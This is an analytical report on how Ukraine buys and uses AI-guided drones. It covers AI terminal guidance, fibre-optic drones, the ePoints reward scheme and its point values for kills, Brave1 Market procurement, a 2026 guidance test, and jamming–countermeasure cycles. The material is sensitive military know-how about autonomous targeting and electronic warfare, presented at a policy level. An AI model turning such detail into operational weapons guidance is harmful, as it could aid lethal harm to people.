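Later evidence has made the claim out of date. Axe reports that AI guidance spread widely among FPV drones from 2025 and among mid-range drones from 2026. In about three months, Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets, American attack drones with a range of over 200 kilometres (Rozouvan, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, 2026). Most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The figures come from one unnamed defence source and may be somewhat off, but by that count Ukraine used as many Hornets in three months as the army bought AI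 drones in all of 2024. Several of the technical complaints are also out of date. In a September 2026 test, six of seven companies passed by detecting a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hitting it.

Ukraine's defence ministry now counts more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use against Russian targets and more than 200 companies that make AI-enabled drones. Soldiers can choose from 46 AI products on the Brave1 Market. The ministry wants every drone on the front line to have AI and computer vision, though it says that a human still approves each strike. Fedorov, by then out of office, said in September 2026 that drones carried out 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). If that figure is accurate, meeting the ministry's aim would mean that nearly all of the army's strikes involve AI.

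In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that successful AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold since the beginning of 2026, but it gives no baseline. The number could have risen from 100 a month to 1,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000, which is a large difference for an army that uses more than 200,000 FPV drones a month. The increase could come from more drones, better software or more complete reporting. Together with the Hornet figures, it is good evidence of rapid growth, but it does not show what share of all strikes uses AI.

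The sceptics' case has held up better on full autonomy. More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told Euromaidan Press in spring 2026 that no weapon yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack without a human pilot, although the separate functions were already common. The Hornet may have come closer to combining them, since Janes, the defence publisher Rozouvan writes for, describes the Hornet's system as capable of detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously.

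### Fibre-optic drones as a test case

Fibre-optic drones are a test of how much the war needed AI in particular. Jamming does not affect them because the pilot's commands and the video travel through a thin cable that unwinds behind the drone. If Ukraine only needed drones that jamming could not stop, fibre-optic drones should have taken much of the market for terminal guidance.

One of Molloy's interviewees said their company built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. Russia was the first to use such drones on a large scale. A Ukrainian radio specialist documented the Russian version in March 2024, and Ukrainians had copied it within a week, but mass production took them much longer. According to the Atlantic Council, the drones helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable. Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025.

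During this period, fibre-optic cable probably delayed demand for autonomy. The Institute for the Study of War judged that Russian developers had turned to fibre-optic drones in the hope of gaining an advantage without waiting for machine vision to mature. A Ukrainian company commander said in 2025 that the priority was to bring fibre-optic drones into use. But armies bought the cable partly because guidance software was unreliable, so better software in 2024 might have reduced demand for it.

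Fibre-optic drone deliveries and AI-guided strikes both rose rapidly from 2025. Ukraine's procurement agency delivered 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025 and 92% as many in under four months of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), an officer in one National Guard brigade said the state met at most about a third of units' demand for fibre-optic drones, so orders would presumably have been higher with more money or more cable.

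Most drones still used radio. KSE Institute estimates that about 15% of Russian drones had fibre-optic links. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), a weaker source, gives 24% for Russia and 32% for Ukraine.

The cable's spool is heavy, and the drone has to fly slowly among trees or the cable may snag. Soldiers told CEPA, another Washington think tank, that they disliked the limited range and the time it took to prepare the drones. The typical range in January 2026 was 15 to 25 kilometres, according to Molloy, with reports of up to 65. Component prices have also risen sharply at times. Above all, a fibre-optic drone needs a pilot for the whole flight, so it doesn't help an army that is short of people, and no such cable reaches as far as a Hornet flies.

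The cable even created some new demand for autonomy. Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that Russian drone attacks, including ones with fibre-optic drones, destroyed so many Ukrainian trucks and pickups that the army came to rely more on ground robots for supplies. Fibre-optic drones seem to have taken some of the short-range market for autonomy and delayed part of the rest. They had much less effect on the demand for long-range navigation, interceptors and labour-saving software.

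### Russia on the same front

Russia fought on the same front with a more centralised purchasing system, so comparing it with Ukraine might help separate the influence of the battlefield from that of purchasing rules. The battlefield is the more likely cause of any capability that both armies ended up with, while differences between them are more likely to reflect how each one buys.

Russia and Ukraine converged on many of the same capabilities. Russia introduced machine vision on the Lancet in the second half of 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that navigates with stored maps and image recognition and homes in on a target chosen by its operator. Both armies have experimented with small groups of cooperating drones, and both adopted fibre-optic control. Both also wanted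 interceptors, although Russia has been trying to scale up fibre-optic drones for use against Ukraine's heavy bomber drones, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

The countries differed more in what they produced in quantity, and when. According to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*, captured equipment and intercepted messages suggest that Russia innovates more slowly but deploys proven designs in volume. Fibre-optic drones fit that description. Russia also put about $3 billion into 407 aircraft companies in 2023 and 2024. But it brought the volunteer groups behind many of its drone innovations under state control and restricted their visits to the front, which the Institute for the Study of War expected to make technical breakthroughs harder.

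Ukraine's clearest lead was in shared data. Kateryna Stepanenko, a researcher at the institute, told Euromaidan Press in spring 2026 that Russia still had no equivalent of DELTA for its models to learn from. Russia needed such a system at least as much as Ukraine did, so need alone cannot explain the difference. Ukraine may have led because it was open to software that volunteers had built with frontline troops.

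Several other factors confound the comparison. Each side captures and copies the other's drones, so some of the convergence is imitation. Both also depend on Chinese components, and developers in both countries had access to the same advances in civilian computer vision. Russia has more money and people, while Ukraine can get products like the Hornet from its partners, and these differences would have produced some divergence under any purchasing rules. Battlefield conditions explain fairly well why both armies wanted guidance that survives jamming, but the evidence that purchasing rules determined who got it first is weaker.

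### What remained undeveloped

KSE Institute quotes observers who call Ukraine's military AI sector "largely reactive and ad hoc". Most of the sector's products are for aircraft. Ground robots have only begun to drive themselves, and autonomy at sea and under water needs considerably more work. The frontline soldiers Kostiuk and colleagues interviewed were cautious about large swarms because swarms would raise the price of each drone and require reliable communication between drones in places where jamming makes even one link difficult.

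Developers have also done little with neural networks that control a vehicle directly, without conventional code to check each step. KSE Institute thinks this approach could be transformative, but it carries high technical risk, and a company that needs a sale this year has good reason to improve a tracker that soldiers already use instead. It is hard to tell how much of the neglect comes from buyers and how much from technical difficulty.

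Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have been of some use in sorting intercepted messages and other intelligence. They were much less useful with maps, which are a commander's main tool. KSE Institute warned in March 2026 that a model asked to show every tank within ten kilometres might give inconsistent answers instead of reliable coordinates. General-purpose models have improved quickly since then, so this weakness may not last, but Ukraine's drone makers had already built their products around much smaller models by the time of that warning.

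## How does Ukraine turn battlefield results into orders?

Ukrainian drone makers used to sell to the state without learning much about how their products performed. According to CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital*, units estimated their needs for the year, the General Staff combined the requests, and the Defence Procurement Agency held tenders and sent the drones to warehouses. Large orders got good prices, but delivery could take months, and soldiers' feedback almost never reached manufacturers. The government also gave nearly 700 units their own budgets to buy directly. That was faster and put soldiers in touch with engineers, but no unit at war could keep up with hundreds of firms. Many stuck with suppliers they already knew, and the defence ministry could no longer track much of what its army was using.

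The present system leaves part of the choice to the units and records the results in one place. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, proposed it in summer 2023, but senior officers rejected it. "The idea seemed insane to them," Fedorov told Shuster (2025), in *How Ukraine Gamified Drone Warfare*. President Volodymyr Zelensky approved it in 2024, and it began that August as the Army of Drones Bonus programme.

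Brave1 handles much of this work. Its head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told RBC-Ukraine in *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів* that several ministries and the National Security and Defence Council wanted one organisation that manufacturers, soldiers, investors and universities could all deal with. Brave1 gives start-ups grants of 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias (roughly $11,000 to $180,000) and helps draft changes to the industry's rules. It also runs the market where units spend their ePoints.

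### From a video to a delivery

In outline, the procedure that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence sets out in *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence* works like this:

1. A unit uploads video or photographs of a destroyed target to DELTA.
2. Reviewers verify the claim, and the unit receives ePoints.
3. An authorised member of the unit opens the Brave1 Market, an online catalogue, and orders equipment with the points.
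4. The order goes to DOT-Chain Defence, the procurement agency's system for orders, deliveries and documents.
5. The manufacturer delivers the equipment to the unit.
6. The supplier, the unit's commander and the agency sign for it, and the state pays.

Each claimed battlefield result needs at least two supporting videos, The Washington Post reports in *Ukraine turns war into a video game*. In the case the newspaper describes, the attack drone filmed its approach and a surveillance drone filmed the result. Brave1 took over verification of these claims under a 2025 government resolution, according to dev.ua's *e-points 2.0*. Once an order is placed, delivery takes an average of 10 days.

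Officials keep the full list of point values secret, but many of the values have become public. The Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026), a legal analysis from the US military academy at West Point, lists 12 points for killing a soldier, 25 for killing a drone operator and 40 for destroying a tank. Capturing a soldier with the help of a drone earns 120. The points go to the unit, not the pilot. Units can exchange 1.3 points for a basic attack drone, so killing one soldier earns enough for about nine. A unit that uses fewer than nine drones per kill earns more drones than it uses and can fly more missions. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* quotes a description of this as "a self-reinforcing cycle".

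In November 2026 the National Guard valued its units' 1.7 million accumulated points at $195 million, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). That is about $115 a point. Petrov reports in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* that Brave1 awarded 914,101 points in May 2026, which would be worth about $105 million at that rate. Hrytseniuk puts purchases with points since the spring at about 5 billion hryvnias a month, which is close to that amount.

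By June 2026, more than 400 combat units had ordered equipment worth over 33 billion hryvnias (roughly $750 million) in less than a year, including more than 500,000 drones, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. These orders add to a larger central supply. They averaged about 50,000 drones a month over about ten months, while the army uses more than 200,000 FPV drones a month. What units order with their points therefore matters most if it also changes what the state buys centrally.

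### From a ranking to central orders

In early 2026 Fedorov, by then defence minister, signed an order meant to bring this about. As Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explains in *Ministry of Defence changes approach to drone procurement*, the General Staff turns units' requests into a list of the types of drone the army needs. The list gives technical specifications but no brands or manufacturers. A product ranking based on data from five systems then determines which drones meet the need.

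| System | Data it supplies |
|---|---|
| ePoints | Verified combat results for each product |
| Brave1 Market and DOT-Chain Defence | What units buy when they choose for themselves |
| DELTA and Mission Control | How units use drones in combat |

The order also allocates 80% of the funds to products that have proved effective in these data and 20% to new products that units will test in combat.

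The ministry exaggerates when it says that the new method generates demand "automatically" and removes human intervention. Officers still write the specifications, officials set the point values, and Brave1 decides which strikes count. Someone also had to choose how much weight each data source gets in the ranking, and the ministry's announcement omits both the weights and the threshold for calling a product proven. The ranking does make it harder for an official to keep buying a drone that never hits its targets.

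Units earn no extra points for using AI. A strike by a skilled pilot or by a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable earns as much as one with terminal guidance. Some units have experimented with systems that decide when to fire, and those strikes count the same as any others. "A kill is a kill," Fedorov told Shuster. AI therefore sells when it gets more results for the price.

One exception could be a multiplier that gives extra points for innovative use of unmanned systems. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence introduced it in *Updated e-Points system* to find and spread effective tactics, but did not give its size or define "innovative". The multiplier in effect subsidizes AI if reviewers count AI as innovative, but it may do little for developers if reviewers take the word to mean new tactics with existing drones.

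### How point values reach the engineers

Manufacturers have been able to follow their products' results online since January 2026. The dashboards described in ArmyInform's *Real-Time feedback* (2026) show each firm its share of purchases made with points, its number of hits, the points those hits earned and its rank among similar products. They also list the units that use the product most, the types of target it hits and how far from the front line it operates. A firm can see, for instance, that its drone does well against vehicles and badly against infantry. The dashboards do not show why, so an engineer still has to talk to the soldiers.

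A change in point values could alter what a firm works on. Suppose soldiers use a firm's drone against both vehicles and infantry, and the firm can afford one software upgrade this quarter. Better tracking of vehicles would add 4 vehicle hits per 100 drones, and better recognition of infantry would add 8 infantry hits. At 20 points per vehicle, the first upgrade would earn 80 more points, so the second would earn more only if each infantry hit were worth over 10 points. The gains are invented, but Ukraine has used two different values for infantry.

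| Upgrade | Extra points per 100 drones if an infantryman earns 6 | Extra points per 100 drones if an infantryman earns 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle tracking | 80 | 80 |
| Infantry recognition | 48 | 96 |

The firm should improve vehicle tracking at 6 points but work on recognising infantry at 12, even though the technology and its cost haven't changed. It would then collect different training images and might choose a different camera. The ranking also influences central orders, so the firm has more at stake than the units' points.

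Ukraine doubled the value of an infantryman from 6 to 12 points in September 2025. That month drone units reported more than 18,000 enemy soldiers eliminated, twice as many as in October 2024, according to Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*. Fedorov had reported a similar effect from an earlier increase of 4 points to 6, after which "the kill count doubled in a month". It is hard to know how much of this came from the points, because the number of participating units had also grown, from 95 to 400 according to the Guardian. More units submitting videos would raise the count even if nobody fought differently.

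The battlefield was also changing. Hrytseniuk told The Washington Post that Russia had pulled its equipment back from the front and was sending in small groups of infantry instead, which "dictated" the new values. If so, firms had reason to work on infantry recognition anyway, and the points signalled a need that already existed. The same problem comes up with air defence. Fedorov raised the reward for shooting down Russian drones and told Shuster, "We're just creating the incentives to build it," but manufacturers already had a strong reason to build interceptors because of the nightly raids.

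Points can still speed up the response, because they show small firms what a general's priorities are. Encompass' *A Brave1 for NATO*, which argues that the alliance should copy the scheme, describes officials adjusting the values from week to week. A software team cannot change direction that often. Frequent changes could even make firms cautious, since the values may change before a six-month upgrade is finished. Since August 2026, units have been able to request what they want more directly by ordering drones with a particular radio link, camera or payload, according to Delo.ua's *Військові зможуть замовляти дрони під конкретні завдання через Brave1 Market*.

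### The September 2026 guidance test

Combat results come too late to guide orders for a product that hardly anyone has used, and they do not show how much the software contributed to a hit. In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1 announced the results of what they called the first large test of automatic guidance with a single scenario and clear criteria. Seven firms took part with multirotor drones larger than 10 inches that could carry at least 2 kilograms.

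Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, then detect and lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. The pilot let go of the controls, and the drone had to hit the vehicle on its own. Each firm had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven firms passed, and the organisers recommended their products for purchase.

Two hits in three is a fairly low bar. If a drone hits with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is

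P(pass) = 3p² − 2p³

A drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing, and one that hits 80% of the time has about a 90% chance. The overall result is more informative than any single firm's. If all seven drones had hit only half the time, there would have been only about a 6% chance of six or more passing. As a group, the drones therefore probably hit more than half the time, but the test could not reliably distinguish a good product from an excellent one.

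In its announcement, the ministry did not mention jamming, decoys, civilians or bad weather, or name any of the firms. Jamming the pilot's radio should matter little once the software has taken over, but it could stop a drone from getting within 500 metres of the target. The omission of decoys is a bigger gap, because a drone that goes for anything shaped like a vehicle would do well on a test range with only one vehicle but badly in a field with three wrecks and a dummy.

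The criteria also gave firms no reason to develop software that can call off an attack. If a civilian car had driven into view and the software had called off the attack, the attempt would have counted as a miss. The ministry says that a human decides on every strike, so the pilot has to make this judgement before the software takes over. A firm that wants to pass will improve detection range and accuracy first.

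Combat should expose some of what the test left out, such as weakness against jamming. A drone that fails in combat will earn few points and lose its place in the ranking, but only after soldiers have relied on it. Harm to civilians may not show up in the ranking, because units upload videos to claim points.

### Crew and machine share the credit

A hit depends not only on the drone but also on the pilot, the weather and the number of targets nearby. These other factors can badly distort a ranking of drones. In the following invented example, veterans mostly fly drone A and beginners mostly fly drone B.

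| | Veteran crews | New crews | All crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 45 hits in 90 flights (50%) | 1 hit in 10 flights (10%) | 46% |
| Drone B | 6 hits in 10 flights (60%) | 18 hits in 90 flights (20%) | 24% |

Drone B is better for both kinds of crew, but drone A has almost twice the overall hit rate, an example of Simpson's paradox. This matters for AI because guidance software probably helps beginners most, so a simple ranking could undervalue a product that new pilots use. The best units get the best hardware first, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency*, so their skill could also make a new product look better than it is.

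A few units also strongly influence what sells. The special operations centre of Ukraine's security service earned 101,074 points in May 2026, about 11% of the total, and an elite drone brigade earned another 7%. These units may be the best judges of equipment, but they have engineers and workshops that ordinary battalions lack, so a drone that needs careful preparation could suit them and work poorly for other units.

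The state has the data to correct for much of this, since its systems record who used a product, where and against what. It could compare drones flown by similar crews in similar conditions. It could also divide hits by the number of drones delivered, so that a product does not rank high just because soldiers fly it often. Neither correction appears in public descriptions of the ranking. Separating the software's effect from that of the rest of the drone would be harder, because the two are delivered together and a good airframe can make mediocre guidance look effective.

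### What a camera can verify

*Gamified War in Ukraine* (Al-Majdalani, 2026) applies Goodhart's law to the points. The law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A unit might attack targets that earn many points but matter little, or send several drones at a target that another unit is already attacking. Work such as repair and resupply is easy to neglect because it produces no dramatic video.

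In 2025, people who appeared to be soldiers were already complaining about this under one of Fedorov's social media posts, dev.ua reported in *It reminds me of football in the yard*. One wrote that everyone flew drones to any target that reconnaissance found, and that friendly drones had collided and exploded. Others said units shared less information, or commanders thought more about their rating than about working together. A few posts cannot show how common these problems were, but they match what Goodhart's law would predict.

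Fedorov defended the scheme in the same thread, saying that soldiers got drones they had chosen themselves and the state got high-quality data. Officials have since addressed part of the complaint by also awarding points for reconnaissance, evacuation and supply missions. Petrov reports that a unit can earn points by replacing an ordinary supply run with an unmanned one. This should increase demand for ground robots and for software that helps them drive.

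A ranking that depends on verified hits makes it harder to reward equipment whose benefit never appears on video. When jamming keeps a Russian drone away, there is no attack to record. Software that helps a commander choose a better plan may improve the results of ten units, but all of them will credit the drones they flew. Jamming and planning software could both be more valuable than another small improvement in target tracking, but the results of tracking appear on video. Jammers do still have a market, because units can spend their points on them.

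Because soldiers need video to earn points, the system also rewards them for documenting what they do, which gives the army intelligence and helps it plan supplies, according to an essay for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences. Tired soldiers would otherwise have little reason to upload anything. The records are also useful for training AI models.

### Newcomers and established firms

The 80/20 rule favours firms with a combat record. A new product must compete for the smaller share of central funds until it has enough combat results, while sales of an established product can fund its next version. Established firms can also use their dashboards to learn things about the front that a newcomer would have to find out another way.

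Newcomers can also enter the market through units' own orders. The catalogue had just over 150 models when the new version of the programme started in August 2025, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*, and more than 800 products by June 2026. Units can also order FPV drones that have not completed the state's usual approval process. The market is therefore far from closed, but the catalogue can include products that nobody orders, so its size does not show how much money goes to newcomers.

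Before a manufacturer can enter the catalogue, the procurement agency must qualify it and sign a preliminary agreement with it. Under the contracts CSIS describes, the agency sets a maximum quantity but does not promise to buy it, and it pays only after delivery. A start-up may have to buy parts for a thousand drones before it receives any money, which is easier for a firm with investors or earlier sales.

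Brave1's grants are meant for products that the market neglects. Hrytseniuk told RBC-Ukraine that Brave1 stops funding a field once it can attract money elsewhere, then moves to fields that have not grown by themselves. Remote control was an earlier priority, and Hrytseniuk says it became standard for interceptors within a year. Current priorities include radar, laser air defence and humanoid robots. Hrytseniuk admits that the grants are hardly noticeable beside the money spent on finished products. They can help a firm build a prototype, but further development depends on orders.

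The rule could favour AI that fits into existing products over designs that start from scratch. If a firm adds new guidance software to a proven drone and the ministry still treats the drone as proven, the upgrade may qualify for the larger share of the money. A start-up with better software in an unfamiliar drone would have to compete for the smaller share. The ministry's announcement does not say how much a drone can change before it counts as new.

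### Corruption risks

Ukraine's National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP) had identified three weaknesses in the old method. Officials had too much freedom in deciding what the army needed, often asked for a product by name, and did not properly consider how products had performed at the front. An official who wanted to favour a firm could write its drone into the request. The agency says the new order follows its recommendations, and the order addresses all three weaknesses.

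An official can still write a specification that only one drone meets. Others can influence the outcome by setting point values or deciding which claims to accept, and a manufacturer might offer a unit favours in return for its points. Brave1 gives firms grants, helps test their products, runs the market and verifies the hits that determine their rank. Combining these roles is convenient for a country at war, but it means that Brave1's mistakes or favouritism could affect a firm at every stage. Publishing the ranking formula and having outsiders recheck a sample of videos would reduce the risk.

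Pavlo Yelizarov, who commands the drone unit Lasar's Group, told Shuster that the public rankings help Russia decide which units to attack first, and that a database with so much sensitive information could fall into the wrong hands.

### Does it turn killing into a game?

Fedorov said the aim was "to gamify" the war. A psychologist at one drone unit said that pilots seldom showed signs of psychological damage because the violence was more abstract to them. This may be good for the pilots, but it worries Gyunduz Mamedov, a former prosecutor who advises the armed forces on the ethics of drone warfare. He told Shuster that some of the new systems can make the war "feel less real", and that soldiers may then find it harder to return from it with their humanity intact.

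The founder of one unit called the scheme an antidote to false reports, because commanders must now produce a video to get credit for a strike. The founder also said it gave exhausted people extra motivation when patriotism was no longer enough. But Yelizarov argued that a professional army should have its own ways of judging strikes and deciding who gets more drones. Lasar's Group refused to take part at first but joined at the end of 2024, and Yelizarov concedes that the points have made drone warfare more efficient.

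In a 2026 article in *International Politics*, Murphy thinks that comparing the programme to a game misses its main function, which is to get equipment to units that need it. This seems right about its purpose, since the prize is more equipment for the unit, and pilots would be killing people through a screen with or without points. But the procurement works by rewarding kills, so calling it logistics does not remove the moral objection.

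The law on such rewards is not entirely clear. Britain's military manual prohibits rewards for killing enemies in general or a class of enemies such as officers. According to the Lieber Institute's analysis, Ukraine's programme is still probably lawful, because it rewards attacks that the law already allows and does not deny enemy soldiers their protections. An army that follows the British manual would have to resolve this before copying the points system. *Ready Soldier One* (2025), an earlier Lieber Institute article, argues that the videos could even improve compliance by creating evidence for investigators. It also acknowledges that units might leave out questionable strikes, or attack on incomplete intelligence to earn points. The high reward for prisoners gives crews a reason to accept a surrender, at least when they can recognise one.

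Some developers withhold capabilities even when the points system would reward them for providing them. Skyfall, which makes the Vampire heavy bomber, lets pilots hand control to software in flight, but in 2025 it had not given units fully autonomous targeting. The drone's developer told Shuster that the company had the technology but first wanted a solid way to prevent errors. "Who takes responsibility if the drone opens fire and ends up killing civilians?" the developer asked. A less cautious competitor could have earned its customers more points.

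## How fast do products change, and what does speed favour?

Combat results can guide a firm only if it can change its product before the front changes again. In *Innovation Under Fire*, Phachulia (2026) writes that the war in Ukraine has shortened development cycles from years to weeks or even days. Some cycles are that short, but claims like this often treat four different intervals as one.

| Interval | Starts when | Ends when |
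|---|---|---|
| Delivery | A unit orders an existing product | The product reaches the unit |
| Revision | Soldiers report a fault or a new need | They have the corrected version |
| Countermeasure | A new enemy technique appears at the front | A defence against it appears there |
| Approval | A firm offers a new product | The army may buy it |

The firmest figures are for delivery times. Besides the 10-day average for market orders, Digital State UA reports that the first one took six days. Odessa Journal's *Ivan Havryliuk* reports that Havryliuk, then first deputy defence minister, gave an average of about two weeks for the same delivery system and several months for central orders. These figures measure how well the supply system works, not how fast products improve, since a firm could deliver an outdated drone in a day.

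Havryliuk also said that the technical requirements for drones change almost every one to three months. Estimates of how quickly countermeasures appear are similar. KSE Institute reports that new jammers reached the front within two to three months after drones began operating between 500 and 600 MHz. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, put the cycle for both armies at two weeks to three months, according to CEPA. So the two or three days that executives described to CSIS were probably exceptions, perhaps changes of tactics or settings that needed no new equipment.

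Slow delivery can use up the whole period in which a new product works. Suppose a drone on a new frequency is safe from jamming for 60 to 90 days. A unit that orders it on the first day and receives it 10 days later gets 50 to 80 days of use before jamming starts. If a central order takes three months, the drones arrive when jamming starts or after it.

How long a revision takes depends heavily on what has to change, and most of the figures come from companies. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that Anduril, an American defence company, says it fixed a software fault in its Altius drone within two days. In *Time Domain*, Honcharuk (2026) contrasts modular equipment, which engineers can modify within a week, with platforms that take years to change.

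The approval interval is the hardest to determine. Ukraine has simplified codification, the procedure that admits a product to the army's official list. It also lets firms without state contracts take part in field trials and starts the contracting process if their drones prove effective, according to Prus in *Ukraine tests new long-range FPV drones as Brave1 accelerates battlefield deployment*. In one such trial, eight manufacturers flew drones up to 25 kilometres under several kinds of jamming. The ministry did not say how many days the whole process takes, so it cannot be compared with the ministry's 45-day target.

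### Drones against jammers

The contest between small drones and jammers has gone through several cycles since 2022. In the spring of that year, Ukrainian units used Chinese camera drones to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Russia responded with large truck-mounted jammers. By autumn the Ukrainians had strengthened their signals enough for the drones to fly slightly further. They added FPV attack drones in early 2023. During that year, jammers shrank from systems weighing several tons to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms.

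Drone makers then moved to other frequencies, and jammer makers followed them. Some Russian drones began to switch frequency during a flight, so a jammer covering one fixed band was no longer enough. Ukrainian firms responded with equipment that covered more frequencies and software that adapted to the signal. Fibre-optic drones avoided jamming altogether in 2024, and machine vision made drones less vulnerable to it in 2025. KSE Institute reports that Russian drones with machine vision can detect a target from 300 to 500 metres, which leaves very little time to jam them. Defenders have therefore gone back to physical means, such as nets, shotguns and interceptor drones.

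While Russia and Ukraine both relied on radio, they could respond to each other within weeks or months by changing frequencies. Moving to guidance that jamming could not stop took much longer. Russia introduced machine vision on the Lancet in 2023, but AI guidance spread widely among Ukraine's FPV drones only from 2025. A two-week cycle is therefore realistic for small adjustments, but about two years is more realistic for a new kind of guidance. That is still fast compared with the Pentagon's 12-year programmes.

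Naval drones have changed more slowly. Kostiuk and colleagues divide the development of Ukraine's naval drones into three stages of roughly a year each. Russia's barriers, patrols and interceptor drones blunted Ukrainian attacks for a time, and Ukraine responded with multi-purpose boats that use AI, according to DGAP, a German think tank. Cost is probably one reason for the slower pace. KSE Institute puts the price of a naval drone at about $221,000 to $250,000, so developers can't afford to lose them in trials as freely as FPV drones.

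### What short cycles favour

Short cycles favour products that engineers can change and retest quickly, which is another reason to prefer narrow AI functions. If a tracker loses vehicles behind trees, engineers can collect examples, retrain the model and retest tracking alone, without retesting the software that runs the rest of the mission.

Speed also moves work from hardware to software. In many current Ukrainian jammers, software provides 60–80% of the capability, according to KSE Institute. Their makers are exploring a limited use of AI, to identify a signal and propose a way to jam it. An operator still makes the decision, since a mistake could cut off friendly drones.

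Cheap, replaceable modules should have a similar advantage, but guidance modules have proved hard to move between drones. Caitlin Lee of RAND, an American research organisation, says in United24 Media's *Ukraine’s Guerrilla Drone Warfare is Spurring a US Military Shift* that modular systems are much harder to develop than they sound. A firm that makes both the drone and its software can change them together without waiting for a supplier. In the short run, speed may therefore favour integrated products, even if interchangeable parts would help the army as a whole.

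Engineers near the front can revise products faster because they can see faults themselves and talk to the crew. Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen (2026) found in *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* that innovation came more often from trial and error between brigades and engineers than from central planning. Some brigades now have their own research and production teams. But soldiers do not always want to help companies. The commander of one FPV unit told United24 Media that it shared its experience only with other military units, because civilian firms "take what we develop and try to sell it back to us".

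Honcharuk, a former prime minister who now chairs the drone company UFORCE, goes further and argues that speed of adaptation matters more than the quality of any one system. He points out that the Unmanned Systems Forces make up about 2% of Ukraine's forces but inflict more than 30% of Russian losses. However, these units specialise in drone attacks, while much of the army holds ground or moves supplies, so the figures do not isolate the effect of speed. He also says, plausibly, that a unit which updates its technology and tactics every six weeks will outperform one that does so once a year, though these numbers are illustrative rather than measured.

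### What short cycles work against

Common standards are hard to maintain when everyone keeps changing their equipment. Ukraine lost up to half of its drones in 2023 to friendly fire, KSE Institute reports in its discussion of badly coordinated jamming. A shared frequency plan would prevent many such losses, but someone has to revise it whenever drones or jammers move to a new band. By 2025, Ukraine's decentralised purchasing had produced "a zoo of incompatible systems", according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's publication The Strategist.

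Documentation and training have trouble keeping up too. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that tactical lessons can become outdated within weeks, but conclude that armies cannot shorten training cycles and so must start early. A developer can send out new software overnight, but pilots still have to learn what has changed. Some crews have a support chat with the manufacturer, which is probably more useful to them than an old manual. The chat is much less useful to the next unit that receives the drone, or to anyone who later investigates a mistake.

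Frequent releases also make it harder to test products in rare conditions. A firm that releases a version every six weeks will release eight or nine between one winter and the next, so most will never fly in snow. Even ordinary use exposes faults that a longer test might have caught. Vibration loosens the bolts of ground robots and damages their electronics, and crews have to inspect the robots after every mission. An army can tolerate such faults in a cheap machine that saves soldiers from a dangerous journey, but it should be much less tolerant of software that mistakes an unusual civilian vehicle for a target.

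Long-term research has probably suffered most. Underwater drones, for example, need navigation, sensing and communication that work through water. KSE Institute reports that a high-grade navigation system can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that sonar is expensive and slow to develop. Private investment in maritime drones tends to come in waves after successful operations, which does little for projects that need years of steady funding. High costs might have held this field back under any purchasing system, but a market that rewards quick results also makes it harder for underwater drone projects to attract engineers. The state can protect some longer projects. Sweijs and colleagues give Ukraine's long-range precision strikes as an example of centrally planned innovation.

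### Foreign drones at the front

Western drones have had a small share of this market. In November 2024, Fedorov said Ukrainian firms had made 96% of the million drones sent to the front that year, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Several well-funded foreign companies also had trouble with conditions that Ukrainian developers faced every day.

Anduril sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones early in the war, but they struggled with Russian jamming. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and the loss of satellite navigation would affect flights. Anduril replied that everyone had problems with jamming at first. In December 2023 it delivered a redesigned model, the Ghost X, which it says dealt with the problems found earlier that year. A Ghost X later crashed during an American exercise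 in Germany because of a rotor fault, which Anduril says it fixed. An American division that used the drone praised its performance but wanted better power management in extreme cold.

The record of Anduril's Altius, which can scout or carry munitions, is more mixed. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which relies on an American newspaper report, says Ukraine's security service stopped using the drones in 2024 after they lost communication and missed their targets. Anduril says its systems have been effective against many valuable targets, and that jamming early in the war left many drones with hit rates of only 10–15%. Britain announced a £30 million order of Altius drones for Ukraine in March 2025, and its defence ministry later told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with them. The security service and the navy could both be right, since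 conditions over the Black Sea differ from those over the land front, but the British ministry had a reason to defend its purchase.

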